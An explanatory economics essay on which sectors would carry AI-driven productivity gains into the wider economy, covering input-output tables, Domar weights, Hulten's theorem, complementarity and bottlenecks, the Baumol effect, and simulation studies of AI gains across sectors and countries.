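# Which sectors would carry AI acceleration into the rest of the economy

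## How a change in one sector reaches the others

Industries supply one another with materials, orders, equipment and ideas, so a change in one usually affects others. Economists have traced such changes since the 1940s, and their work can now be applied to AI. AI acceleration means a sustained rise in the rate at which AI improves and takes over tasks, together with the economic change this causes. It begins in a few industries, chiefly chips, data centres, software and research. How much it affects farms, hospitals, builders and shops depends on which sectors pass it on and which hold it back.

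A sector's size does not determine how much a change in it affects the rest of the economy. Electricity makes up about 4 per cent of the American economy. Summers (2013), in his *Speech at the IMF Economic Forum*, imagined economists concluding from that figure that losing 80 per cent of the power supply would reduce output by no more than 3 per cent. He called this reasoning stupid, since most other production stops without power. Computing, by contrast, has improved enormously without a rise in economic growth. A phone today has about 100 million times as many transistors as the machines of the early 1970s, yet Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it had since the late nineteenth century. Jones adds that growth might have slowed without computers, so they may have contributed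 even though growth did not speed up.

### A small input-output table

Economists usually start tracing these links from an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other industry and what it sells to final buyers. The method goes back to Wassily Leontief, who remarked in a 1941 study of the American economy that a sudden shutdown of Pennsylvania's coal mines paralyses the textile mills of New England. Modern tables cover hundreds of industries. The table below has only two, electricity and "industry", which stands for everything else. The units could be billions of dollars.

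| Seller | To electricity | To industry | To households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Industry | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Labour | 20 | 80 | – | 100 |
| Total | 20 | 95 | 100 | |

Each row shows a seller's customers, and each column shows a buyer's costs. GDP counts only what final buyers spend, which is 5 on electricity and 95 on industry's goods, for a total of 100. Workers earn the same total, 20 from electricity and 80 from industry.

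A sector's Domar weight is its total sales divided by GDP, so electricity has a weight of 0.20 and industry a weight of 0.95. These sum to 1.15 because the electricity that industry buys, worth 0.15 of GDP, is counted twice in sales, once when power companies sell it and again in the price of industry's goods. GDP counts it only as part of those goods. In *Production Networks*, Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) show that, in general, a sector's weight equals its share of household spending plus, for each industry that buys from it, the sector's share of that industry's costs multiplied by that industry's weight. For electricity, this gives 0.05 + (15/95) × 0.95 = 0.20.

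If power companies learn to supply the same electricity with 18 units of labour instead of 20, and cut their price by 10 per cent, households save 0.5 on their own bills. Industry saves 1.5 and, if competition forces it to pass the saving on, its goods cost households 1.5 less. The economy can then make everything it made before with 2 fewer units of labour out of 100, which is the 10 per cent cost saving multiplied by the power sector's weight of 0.20 (Hulten's theorem generalises this calculation). If industry also needs a tenth less labour and a tenth less electricity to make the same goods, the total saving is a little over 11 units, although neither sector cut its own inputs by more than a tenth, because industry's goods gain from both improvements.

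### Four channels

A gain in one sector reaches others most directly through cheaper inputs, as the power companies' saving did. It passes to the sector's customers and then to their customers. In VoxEU's *Networks and macroeconomic shocks*, for example, a change in tyre makers' productivity strongly affects car makers. AI services are likewise an input for law firms and insurers that pay to use them. Haskel (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted prices of these services are falling by 30 per cent, and compares this to the fall in hardware prices in the 1990s and 2000s.

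Customers can also gain when a new supplier appears, even if no existing supplier cuts its price. In *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, Baqaee (2025) describes work with colleagues on Belgian manufacturers, which found that when a firm adds 1 per cent more suppliers, its cost per unit falls by around 0.3 per cent, and that losing suppliers raises it by about as much. They attribute around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018 to this turnover of suppliers, which the simplest accounting leaves out. This suggests that the arrival of new AI firms may matter as well as the prices of existing ones.

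Extra demand travels the other way, upstream to suppliers. If a new buyer in the small table orders 19 more of industry's goods, industry must order 3 more of electricity. In Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi's basic model, such orders don't change relative prices, because labour moves freely between sectors and the cost per unit doesn't rise with output. But a supplier whose factories are already full will raise its price, and its other customers then pay more. Demand from AI data centres has raised the price of memory chips in this way, and *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) links the higher price to a drop in shipments of smartphone processors. An AI boom can therefore hurt a sector well before that sector gains anything from AI.

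The small table leaves out machines because national accountants treat a machine as investment, a final purchase, even though the buyer uses it in production for years. Machine makers nevertheless sell to almost every industry. *The Investment Network, Sectoral Comovement, and the Changing U.S. Business Cycle*, by vom Lehn and Winberry, finds that a few "investment hubs" produce most of the economy's investment goods, and that trouble in these hubs and their main suppliers has large effects on total employment. The evidence concerns booms and recessions, so it is better evidence of how widely changes in the hubs spread than of their effect on long-run growth.

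Handing a task to a machine gives a firm an initial gain and then continuing growth, because machines improve faster than people do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft by Jones and Tonetti (2026), estimates that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At 3 points a year, the machine's relative advantage doubles in a little over twenty years. A warehouse company, for example, can benefit from a robot with better AI control software without doing any AI research, but it has to buy the robot, and the gain spreads only as fast as firms replace their old equipment.

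A monthly subscription to an AI service is an input, while software that a firm buys or builds to use for years counts as capital, like a machine. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, explain that American productivity statistics capture AI use implicitly, through the measure of software capital. Spending by two firms on the same AI tool may therefore appear in different parts of the accounts.

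Ideas can move between sectors without a sale. A discovery in one field may save researchers in another years of work, and it does not wear out when they use it. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, map these flows by recording which patents cite which. They calculate that if the United States spread its research across sectors as efficiently as Japan does, welfare could rise by more than 19.6 per cent. The figure comes from a model, and patents miss much of what scientists and programmers learn from each other, but it gives some idea of how much may depend on how research is divided among sectors.

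AI could work through this channel by helping people do research. Jones suggests it might help to invent, for example, better chips, robots and medical technologies. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) build this idea into their estimates in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They find that AI raises both productivity in the part of the economy that produces innovations and the use of software and similar assets in the rest.

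### Terms for what spreads a gain and what stops it

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of all inputs combined. When the power companies made the same electricity with 18 units of labour instead of 20, their TFP rose by about 11 per cent, because each unit of labour yielded 20/18 times as much. Unlike labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, TFP does not rise merely because workers have more machines.

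The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If the price of electricity rises by 1 per cent relative to wages, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms cut their use of electricity relative to labour. At an elasticity of one, the cut in use offsets the rise in price, so firms divide their spending as before. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case a scarce input limits how much firms can produce with the others.

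Suppose the elasticity of substitution between electricity and labour is 0.5 and the price of electricity doubles. Firms reduce their use of electricity relative to labour by only about 29 per cent, so their spending on it relative to labour rises by about 41 per cent. If the price halves instead, relative spending falls by about 29 per cent. When a complement gets cheaper, then, a larger share of spending goes to the inputs firms must use with it. This is one way to understand the case of computers. Jones observes that the rapid fall in their price has outweighed the spread of their use in determining their share of GDP.

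Most estimates for whole sectors lie below one. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) reports an average of 0.49 across 174 American sectors, with 86 per cent of them under one. About 14 per cent of the estimates are zero or negative, and a negative value makes little economic sense, so the figure for any single sector deserves caution. The general pattern agrees with earlier studies cited by Baqaee and Farhi (2019) in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, some of which found values very close to zero over short periods. Baqaee and Farhi add that firms within a sector are mostly substitutes for one another. For example, one power company can take over another's customers, even though little can replace power itself.

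An amplifier is a sector whose gains raise output elsewhere by more than its own size suggests. Machine makers and research producers are natural candidates because they also affect other sectors through channels that a table of purchases leaves out. A bottleneck, which growth economists also call a weak link, is a sector or task whose slow growth limits output elsewhere. Jones illustrates it with the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer management. Failure at any of these steps can destroy much of the value of the others, and if a product depends on twenty steps, perfecting seventeen may achieve little. Once firms have dealt with one weak link, the next weakest sets the limit.

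A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to invent further things. Syverson (2026) gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as examples, and considers AI plausibly the newest. Even if AI is one, the sectors that use it will not all gain equally or at the same time.

### Speeding up AI and spreading its effects

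Which sectors speed up AI and which sectors carry its effects to the rest of the economy are separate questions. The sectors that speed up AI are upstream of its developers and supply what they need to build and run better models. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes two such inputs: processors, whose cost for a given amount of computing has fallen steeply, and high-bandwidth memory, which has become a constraint as models grow. The sectors that spread AI's effects are downstream, and include the firms that use AI and those firms' customers.

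The sectors that would most speed up AI can differ a good deal from those that would most affect the rest of the economy. A breakthrough in high-bandwidth memory could soon let developers train larger models but do little directly for a hospital or a building firm. Faster medical research could change many lives without improving AI. Software, chip design and AI research plausibly belong in both groups, since better AI helps people improve them and they in turn help people improve AI. If that feedback loop grew, it would have a much stronger effect than a single round of cheaper inputs.

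Confusing the questions also leads people to misread the data. Soto and colleagues find that spending on software, data centres and computing equipment contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026. This contribution is mostly extra demand on suppliers, and it would have appeared even if no user of AI had become more productive. Users' gains are harder to find, partly because, as Soto and colleagues explain, AI's contribution may be spread across all the sectors that buy it as an input. Some studies address only the question about spread. In *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, for instance, Dueñas and Mandel (2026) assume that productivity rises in digital industries and simulate the effects on other industries, without asking what caused the rise.

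Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Input-output accounts measure how far a small change in one sector spreads if purchasing patterns stay as they are today. Simulations let prices, purchases and jobs adjust, but their results depend on the elasticities the modeller chooses. Growth models cover decades and are the main way to study bottlenecks and feedback between research and production. The histories of steam, electricity and computers show what actually happened, but there are only a few such cases. Shortages show what happens when an important supplier produces too little, which may be a poor guide to what happens when it produces far more. Statistics on adoption, investment and productivity are the only direct observations of AI's effects, and they cover just a few years.

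## What a sector's size and position say about its reach

When the power companies in the small table cut their costs by a tenth, the economy saved 2 per cent of its labour, although households spend only 5 per cent of their budget on electricity. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that the same arithmetic works in any efficient economy, however tangled its supply chains. A small rise in one sector's TFP raises real GDP by that rise multiplied by the sector's Domar weight. If several sectors improve at once, their contributions add up:

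growth of GDP = sum over all sectors of (Domar weight × growth of the sector's TFP)

To see why, take the small table again and suppose that electricity's TFP rises 10 per cent and, at first, that nobody changes jobs. The power companies' 20 units of labour supply a tenth more electricity, of which households get an extra 0.5 and industry an extra 1.5. Competitive firms buy electricity up to the point where another dollar's worth adds a dollar to their output, so industry makes about 1.5 more goods. Household consumption therefore rises by about 2 from 100, as the formula predicts.

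People would then change jobs and firms would change what they buy, but for a small improvement these moves add almost nothing to output. This is because a worker already added as much to output in one sector as in the other before the improvement. Otherwise, some employer would have gained by hiring more. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026) show in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* that the theorem requires only efficient production. It holds whatever households' tastes are, and even if they save too much or too little.

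A firm's Domar weight measures what a productivity gain there is worth only if production is efficient, which is a strong condition. If a chip designer with few rivals charges several times its costs, customers buy fewer chips than they would at cost, and an extra worker there adds more to output than the same worker would elsewhere. A gain that draws workers into such a firm is therefore worth more than the firm's Domar weight implies, and one that leads it to shed workers is worth less.

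### Adding up the rounds of purchases

A sector's weight depends on its customers' customers as well as its own. Economists trace these links with a matrix, usually called A, that lists what each industry spends on every other industry's products per dollar of its own sales. Making a dollar of each final good takes the purchases in A. Making those inputs takes further purchases, A × A, and so on back through the chain. The Leontief inverse is the sum of all the rounds:

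L = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Here I stands for the final goods themselves. Each round is smaller than the last because part of every dollar goes to wages and profits instead of to other firms.

In the small table, the chain is short because the power companies buy nothing from industry. A dollar of industry's goods takes 15.8 cents of electricity. If the power companies instead spent a tenth of their revenue on industry's goods, perhaps for repairs, producing that electricity would take 1.6 cents of goods, and those goods would take another quarter of a cent of electricity. Total electricity use would come to just over 16 cents. The later rounds matter more in actual economies, where most industries buy from one another.

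Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues used this matrix in 2012 to ask whether events in single industries can move a whole economy. Suppose every sector's TFP varies by 5 per cent from year to year, independently of the others. With 100 sectors of weight 0.02 each, the changes mostly cancel and GDP varies by about 1 per cent. With 10,000 sectors of weight 0.0002, it varies by only 0.1 per cent. But if one widely used supplier has a weight of 0.2, its variation alone moves GDP by 1 per cent, however finely the rest of the economy is divided. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Mandel and Veetil, 2026) explains the 2012 result by how unevenly links are spread across firms. The more uneven the spread, the less the shocks to individual firms cancel.

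Mandel and Veetil doubt that this accounts for much of the volatility economists observe. They ran random productivity shocks through a reconstructed network of American buyers and sellers, with new shocks arriving before firms had adjusted to the old ones. The resulting fluctuations were an order of magnitude smaller than in an economy that adjusts fully each time. Some earlier models, in which unsold stocks pile up, gave the opposite result, so the dispute is open. But it concerns random shocks, whereas AI's gains would presumably last and so have time to reach the customers' customers, even if late.

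### The weights of actual sectors

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes each industry's total sales, or gross output, in *Gross Output by Industry* (2025). The series of the same name in FRED, the St Louis Fed's database, puts American utilities' sales at $683 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025. With GDP at roughly $31 trillion, their weight is about 2.2 per cent, including gas and water. Electricity made up $388 billion of utilities' $459 billion of value added in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025), so electricity's weight alone is probably about 1.9 per cent. That is roughly half the 4 per cent in the example Summers gave in 2013, when all utilities together came to less than 3 per cent.

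American makers of semiconductors and other electronic components sold $99 billion worth in 2024, not counting sales to one another (FRED's *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing*), which gives them a weight of about 0.3 per cent. The table adds broader sectors, some of them from Ho and colleagues, who calculate weights for eleven parts of the private economy from 1947–2024 data.

| Sector | Sales as a share of GDP | Period | Source |
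|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 0.07% | 2025 | FRED |
| Semiconductors and other components | 0.3% | 2024 | FRED |
| Electricity | about 1.9% | late 2025 | FRED, Federal Reserve |
| Information, including software publishers and data processing | about 9% | early 2024 | FRED |
| Construction | 11.9%* | 1947–2024 | Ho and colleagues |
| Professional and business services, including research firms | 15.0%* | 1947–2024 | Ho and colleagues |
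| Durable goods, including machinery and chips | 33.9%* | 1947–2024 | Ho and colleagues |

*Share of private-sector GDP.

The long-run figures probably overstate the present weight of durable goods, since manufacturing was a larger part of the economy for much of that period. The categories are also broad. The information sector includes telephone companies and film studios as well as software publishers and data-processing firms. Research firms are grouped with lawyers and accountants, and machinery makers with car makers. Each of these industries weighs less than its sector, but the figures do not show how much less. They also miss some of the activity, such as code that a bank's own programmers write, which is not counted in software companies' sales.

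By Hulten's formula, a 10 per cent rise in TFP would add about 0.03 per cent to GDP if it happened in American chip factories, 0.9 per cent across the information sector, and 1.2 per cent in construction. Ho and colleagues' eleven sector weights add up to about 1.9, so a 1 per cent TFP gain in every sector at once would raise private GDP by about 1.9 per cent.

The 0.3 per cent figure for chips is misleading because so many of the chips and computers that American firms use come from abroad. It covers sales by factories in the United States, including exports, but leaves out imported processors and the chips inside imported servers. It is therefore useful for studying American chip factories but not the effects of better chips.

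For imported chips, the relevant weight is what American buyers spend on them. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin 2026) models a foreign price change as entering each industry's costs in proportion to its spending on the import, then passing to that industry's customers through the Leontief inverse. If a country imported chips worth 1 per cent of its GDP, a 10 per cent fall in their price would save it 0.1 per cent of GDP, about three times the figure obtained by using the American factories' weight. Real GDP might barely change at first, since statisticians subtract imports at constant prices, but the country would still gain because its income would buy more.

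### Scarce inputs and large changes

Hulten's formula is exact only for very small changes, because a sector's weight can change as the sector improves. Baqaee and Farhi showed how to correct for this, and the correction is largest when inputs are complements.

When an input accounts for 20 per cent of costs and all other inputs are held fixed, output depends on the quantity of that input, x, and on the elasticity of substitution. With output and x both measured relative to their starting levels, output is (0.2x⁻⁴ + 0.8)^(−1/4) if the elasticity is 0.2 and x^0.2 if it is one.

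| Quantity of the input | Output, elasticity 0.2 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | −29.3% | −12.9% |
| Down 10% | −2.5% | −2.1% |
| Up 10% | +1.7% | +1.9% |
| Doubled | +5.3% | +14.9% |
| Unlimited | +5.7% | no limit |

When the input changes by a tenth, Hulten's estimate of a 2 per cent change in output is close in every case. When the input halves or doubles, his method is far off if the inputs are complements. Doubling the input then captures nearly all the possible gain from adding more of it, because by then the other inputs limit output. The input's share of costs reflects this, falling from 20 per cent to about 1.5 per cent when the input doubles and rising to 80 per cent when it halves.

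Baqaee and Farhi's correction adds a second term to Hulten's formula, equal to half the rate at which the weight changes, multiplied by the square of the productivity change. In the example, this works well for a 10 per cent increase in productivity, but for a doubling it wrongly predicts that output would fall by 1.5 per cent. For the twofold or tenfold improvements that AI developers often talk about, an economist has to solve the whole model.

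Holding the other inputs fixed also makes the case more extreme than it would be if workers could move. If labour makes both the input and everything else, and can switch freely between them, doubling productivity in the input's sector raises output by 11.8 per cent, because the sector needs fewer workers and the others can move to other work. Halving productivity there lowers output by 15.9 per cent. The loss is still larger than the gain, but by much less than when the other inputs are fixed. These effects therefore depend heavily on how quickly people and equipment can move.

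In *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance*, Nakano and Nishimura estimated how strong complementarity is in the United States. For each of 174 sectors, they found the elasticity of substitution that best reproduces its actual costs, given the prices it paid and what it bought. The median is 0.42. They then put the estimates into a model of the economy and gave each sector random shocks that were as likely to be good as bad. The shocks would average out if every elasticity were one. With the estimated elasticities, the average yearly shock to economy-wide TFP was −2.3 per cent, and output settled about 7 per cent lower.

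The direction of that result follows from the arithmetic above, but its size is hard to believe. The losses grow with the square of a sector's volatility, and a few energy and commodity sectors are many times as volatile as the rest. The model also keeps the elasticities it estimated at zero or below.

Gosselin's estimates, which cover 66 industries and include imports, show milder effects. Gosselin finds that a single elasticity for the whole economy is too low for the median industry because spending in sectors related to oil and gas swings so much. With a separate elasticity for each industry, the GDP loss from fluctuations in individual sectors is 17.7 per cent smaller. Compared with the single-elasticity results, car prices respond about 30 per cent less to a disruption of chip imports, while prices for mine and well services respond 27 per cent more to an oil shock. Both studies use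 annual data. Firms can usually redesign more of what they make in ten years than in one, so complementarity and the resulting difference between gains and losses probably diminish over time.

### Suppliers that improve at different speeds

In the analysis so far, a lagging supplier limits what its customers can produce but doesn't affect how fast they improve. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) propose in *Bottlenecks* that a lagging supplier also slows its customers' innovation. Better software and sensors do little for an electric car if its battery is poor. The first Toyota Prius, introduced in 1997, had a nickel battery that could only supplement a petrol engine. Car makers could mass-produce fully electric cars only once they had lithium-ion cells.

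To test the idea, they divided the years from 1977 to 2007 into five-year periods and followed 462 American manufacturing industries. For each industry, they calculated the average and variance of its suppliers' TFP growth, weighting each supplier by how much the industry bought from it. Among industries with the same average supplier growth, TFP grew more slowly in those whose suppliers' growth was more uneven. Doubling the variance was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less TFP growth, compared with average growth of only 1.8 per cent over five years for a manufacturing industry. With the average held constant, faster growth among the slowest tenth of suppliers was associated with faster growth in the industry, while faster growth among the fastest tenth was associated with slightly slower growth.

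Acemoglu and colleagues list makers of pharmaceuticals, basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors among the leading bottlenecks, and makers of surgical instruments and industrial valves among the industries most held back. They also calculate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if the variance of productivity growth across industries had stayed at its 1977–87 level.

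The same shock could hit suppliers and customers together and produce such a pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to rule this out by using technological trends outside the United States to predict the unevenness among suppliers, and got very similar results. They also found that later unevenness among suppliers did not predict an industry's earlier growth. The evidence is weaker for the whole economy. When they added 42 industries outside manufacturing, weighted each industry by its sales and left out industry-specific trends, they could not distinguish the effect from zero, but they could when they included those trends.

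A published *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* argues more broadly that the study does not explain the main turning points in American productivity growth since the Second World War, which were the slowdown after the early 1970s, the speedup of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s. It attributes this to the manufacturing dataset at the core of the study. The objection casts doubt on how much of the national slowdown the theory can explain, but it does not undermine the comparison between industries.

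If the comparison is right, AI acceleration confined to software and chips would help other industries less than the same total progress spread across more of their suppliers. It would still help them, since an advance in any input always helps in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. They also predict that aggregate productivity would take off if the lagging industries caught up, a prediction they call "strong—perhaps even rash" in a quote in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. AI could bring that about if it sped up work on, say, industrial chemicals, but their data end well before anyone could observe it.

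### Gains that arrive through investment

Hulten's theorem describes the effect of a productivity gain in the year it happens, with the stock of machines and buildings fixed. The gain can also lead firms to invest more, and the new capital raises output in later years. Ho and colleagues divide each Domar weight into a part that households consume at once and a part that reaches them later through investment.

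Construction is similar in size to hotels and restaurants, but in the model of Ho and colleagues about 93 per cent of its weight works through later investment, against roughly 11 per cent for hotels and restaurants. Builders sell little to other firms as a routine input but supply much of their investment, including 77 per cent of investment spending in real estate. When construction becomes more productive, the effect on GDP growth a year later is still 82 per cent of the initial effect, whereas almost none of the effect remains after a productivity gain in hotels and restaurants.

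About 70 per cent of the weight of durable goods works through investment, compared with a little over half for professional and business services and about 45 per cent for the information sector.

They check the model against American data from 1947 to 2024 by estimating how TFP growth in each sector relates to GDP growth in the same year and each of the next three years. Over three years, gains in the goods-producing sectors have a larger total effect on GDP than gains in services, although goods make up less than a third of GDP. A gain in construction eventually has about the same effect as one in wholesale and retail trade, whose weight is more than twice as large. A gain in the information sector has a small initial effect and no detectable effect a year later.

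The construction result is the most striking and probably the least secure. Building activity often turns before the rest of the economy, and measured TFP tends to rise when firms use their workers and equipment more fully, so higher TFP in construction could be an early sign of a boom as well as a cause of growth. Ho and colleagues assume that TFP gains are unrelated to the business cycle. The economy's capital stock also grows in the years after a TFP gain in construction, as the model predicts, which supports their account.

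The historical result for the information sector may be a poor guide to AI. For most of the period the sector was mostly telephone companies, broadcasters and publishers, which sold firms little they could use to automate work. The model also sets every elasticity of substitution to one, so it leaves out the losses from complementarity.

### What a table of today's purchases leaves out

An input-output table has no row for products that nobody sells yet. The American military launched the first GPS satellites in 1978, and a table from that time would have shown them as a government purchase. Farmers, drivers and power-grid operators later depended on the signals, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe, but no calculation from the table could have predicted those uses. A firm that develops a capable household robot would start with a Domar weight of zero.

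Nor does a table show which suppliers are already too busy to fill a larger order at today's price.

The largest gap in these measures is that they omit feedback. An input-output table records a dollar spent on chips for washing machines the same way as a dollar spent on chips for training an AI model, although only the second purchase might lead to better AI and, through it, better chips. Hulten's theorem takes each sector's TFP growth as given, so Domar weights can help show how far a gain would spread but not whether it would speed up later gains.

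## Simulations of AI gains in linked economies

Hulten's formula needs a TFP gain for each sector, and AI is too new for anyone to have measured those gains over a decade. Since 2024 economists have instead estimated them from experiments on single tasks and put the estimates into models of whole economies. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, write the usual calculation as a product of three numbers:

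sector's TFP gain = gain on each task that AI helps with × share of the sector's tasks that AI can help with × rise in the share of firms that use AI

AI can help with about 48 per cent of tasks in finance. If it raises productivity on those tasks by 30 per cent, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points over ten years, the sector's TFP rises by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.40, or 5.8 per cent. In construction, AI can help with only 10 to 20 per cent of tasks, so the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 per cent.

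### Where the three numbers come from

The 30 per cent figure comes from experiments, most of which gave an AI tool to some workers and not to others. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reviews seven studies. Call-centre staff, mostly in the Philippines, did 15 per cent more work. American professionals finished a writing task in 40 per cent less time, and freelance programmers finished a coding task in 56 per cent less. The seven results average 37 per cent, or 31 per cent without the three coding studies.

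That average mixes two measures. A worker who needs 40 per cent less time can do 67 per cent more in an hour, since 1/0.6 is 1.67. When Filippucci and colleagues convert every result to output per hour, the average rises to 57 per cent, or 41 per cent without coding. Thirty per cent is low by comparison, but it could still be too high for ordinary workplaces, because experimenters tend to pick tasks that suit AI and many firms have struggled to move past pilot projects.

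The share of tasks comes from O*NET, an American database of the tasks done in each occupation. Human raters judged whether a 2023 language model would let a worker do each task at least 50 per cent faster. A broader measure also counts tasks that would need extra software built around the model. Economists average these ratings over each occupation's tasks and then over each sector's workforce.

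Adoption is the hardest to estimate. On average, about 4 per cent of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI intensively in their core business in 2024. Filippucci and colleagues assume that this share will rise as it did for earlier technologies. Ten years after an easy-to-use version of each appeared, electricity had reached 23 per cent of American firms, computers and the internet had reached 40 per cent, and mobile phones had reached 60 per cent of people. They base their slow, medium and fast scenarios on these three histories.

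### Acemoglu's sum and the OECD's first model

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; circulated from 2024) set the pattern for this work. Kuusi (2025), in *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers*, gives Acemoglu's result as 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade. In round numbers, the calculation assumes that AI can help with a fifth of tasks, that firms use it for a little under a quarter of those, and that it saves 30 per cent of the labour in them. Since labour is about half of costs, TFP then rises by 0.7 per cent in ten years.

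Acemoglu weights sectors by their shares of value added, while Hulten's formula uses Domar weights, which are sales divided by GDP. The two methods give the same total if the first uses productivity gains measured on value added and the second uses gains measured on sales. Suppose industry in the small table needs 10 per cent less labour, 72 units instead of 80. Industry's value added is 80 per cent of GDP, so the gain is 8 per cent of GDP. Measured against sales, industry's costs fall by 8 out of 95, or 8.4 per cent, and multiplying that by its Domar weight of 0.95 again gives 8 per cent. Purchases between industries therefore add nothing to a small gain measured on value added. They help determine who receives it, and they change the total only when gains are large or very uneven, which are the cases Baqaee and Farhi's correction addresses.

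At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) put sector gains into a model with input-output linkages in *Miracle or Myth?* and found that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Much of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from their assumptions. They treat AI as saving capital as well as labour, and their higher estimates assume more uses for AI and 40 per cent adoption. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) likewise attributes the sharpest disagreements among forecasters to assumptions about the share of tasks affected, adoption and complementary investment.

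### The Baumol effect

The OECD model also allowed uneven gains to slow the economy down through the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending, which pulls down average growth. For example, if software gets cheaper and haircuts do not, people will not replace haircuts with software, so haircuts take up more of their spending.

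Its strength depends on the size of the gains, the elasticity of substitution, and whether workers can change sectors. In an economy with two equal halves, where labour is the only input and AI raises productivity in one half only, total output rises as follows.

| Productivity in the fast half | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | +9.5% | +9.3% | +9.1% |
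| Doubles | +41% | +37% | +33% |
| Ten times as high | +216% | +131% | +82% |

The Baumol effect is hardly visible with a 20 per cent gain, which is more than these projections give most sectors, but it removes a large part of the benefit of a tenfold gain.

Filippucci and colleagues show in their appendix that the slowdown is smaller when workers move from the fast half to the slow half, although some official breakdowns of productivity growth record this move as a loss. If workers stay, the fast half produces more than people want at the old price, so its price has to fall much further than if they move. In the tenfold case, the fast half's share of spending drops from 50 to 9 per cent if workers stay and to 24 per cent if they move.

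Kuusi reports that the Baumol effect was large in the OECD's 2024 study when inputs were close to perfect complements. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) updates that study with 65 American industries and estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth. In the update, the Baumol effect stays small if households substitute easily enough between sectors' products, or if workers and capital move freely. Neither condition is safe to assume, because most estimated elasticities between sectors are below one and capital built for one sector, such as a factory, often can't be used in another, such as health care. The stronger reason to expect a small effect is that the projected gains are modest.

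### Seventy-six countries and 45 sectors

*AI Meets Trade* extends the method to the world economy. Filippucci and colleagues use the OECD's input-output tables for 2019, which cover 45 sectors in each of 76 countries. In their model, inputs from different sectors are complements, while the same product from different countries is easier to substitute. Workers can change sectors within a country but capital cannot. The researchers add the AI gains in small steps, recalculating prices and purchases each time, then multiply the rise in income by 1.5 to allow for the investment that would follow.

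In the medium scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person over the next ten years, depending on the OECD country. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 with slow adoption and only the narrower set of tasks, and 0.2 to 1.2 with fast adoption. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. For comparison, computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005.

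The gains come mainly from IT services, finance, publishing and media, professional services and telecommunications. Total factor productivity in most of these sectors rises by more than 10 per cent over the decade in the more optimistic scenarios, compared with about 1 per cent in agriculture, fishing and wood products. The five sectors make up 20 to 40 per cent of value added in countries such as the United States and Britain, but only about 10 per cent in Mexico, Türkiye and Indonesia. If they made up 30 per cent of an economy and gained 10 per cent while everything else gained 3 per cent, the total gain would be 5.1 per cent, and 3 percentage points of it would come from the five sectors.

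Construction, farming and light manufacturing lower the average gain in these projections because language models can speed up little of the work in those sectors. The projections cover only gains from using chatbots, and leave out what would happen if AI helped to design better machines or control them.

Cheaper imports spread some of the gains to countries that adopt little AI themselves. Filippucci and colleagues use the Leontief inverse to trace each foreign gain through the supply chain to a country's households. Over the decade, cheaper imports add around 3 to 4 per cent to incomes in Luxembourg and Ireland, which buy a lot of IT and professional services from abroad. They add 1 to 1.5 per cent in low-adopting countries such as Latvia, Greece and Mexico, where they can account for half or more of the total gain.

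Filippucci and colleagues simulate every country but one adopting AI, leaving out each country in turn. The typical OECD country gains only about 0.03 points a year when left out. Its consumers still pay less for imports, but its firms lose sales at home and abroad to rivals whose prices have fallen. Britain and Israel, which export many of the services that AI helps most, lose about 0.2 points a year when left out. Countries that sell oil and minerals also lose to some degree, because buyers switch easily between suppliers of the same commodity.

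Importers may also learn from their suppliers. If they learn about as fast as patent data suggest, the extra gains are small. In a second version, Filippucci and colleagues set the learning rate about six times as high, which triples Mexico's gain. They chose that rate so that Latin American adoption would catch up with that of the slowest European countries, so the result is an illustration rather than an estimate.

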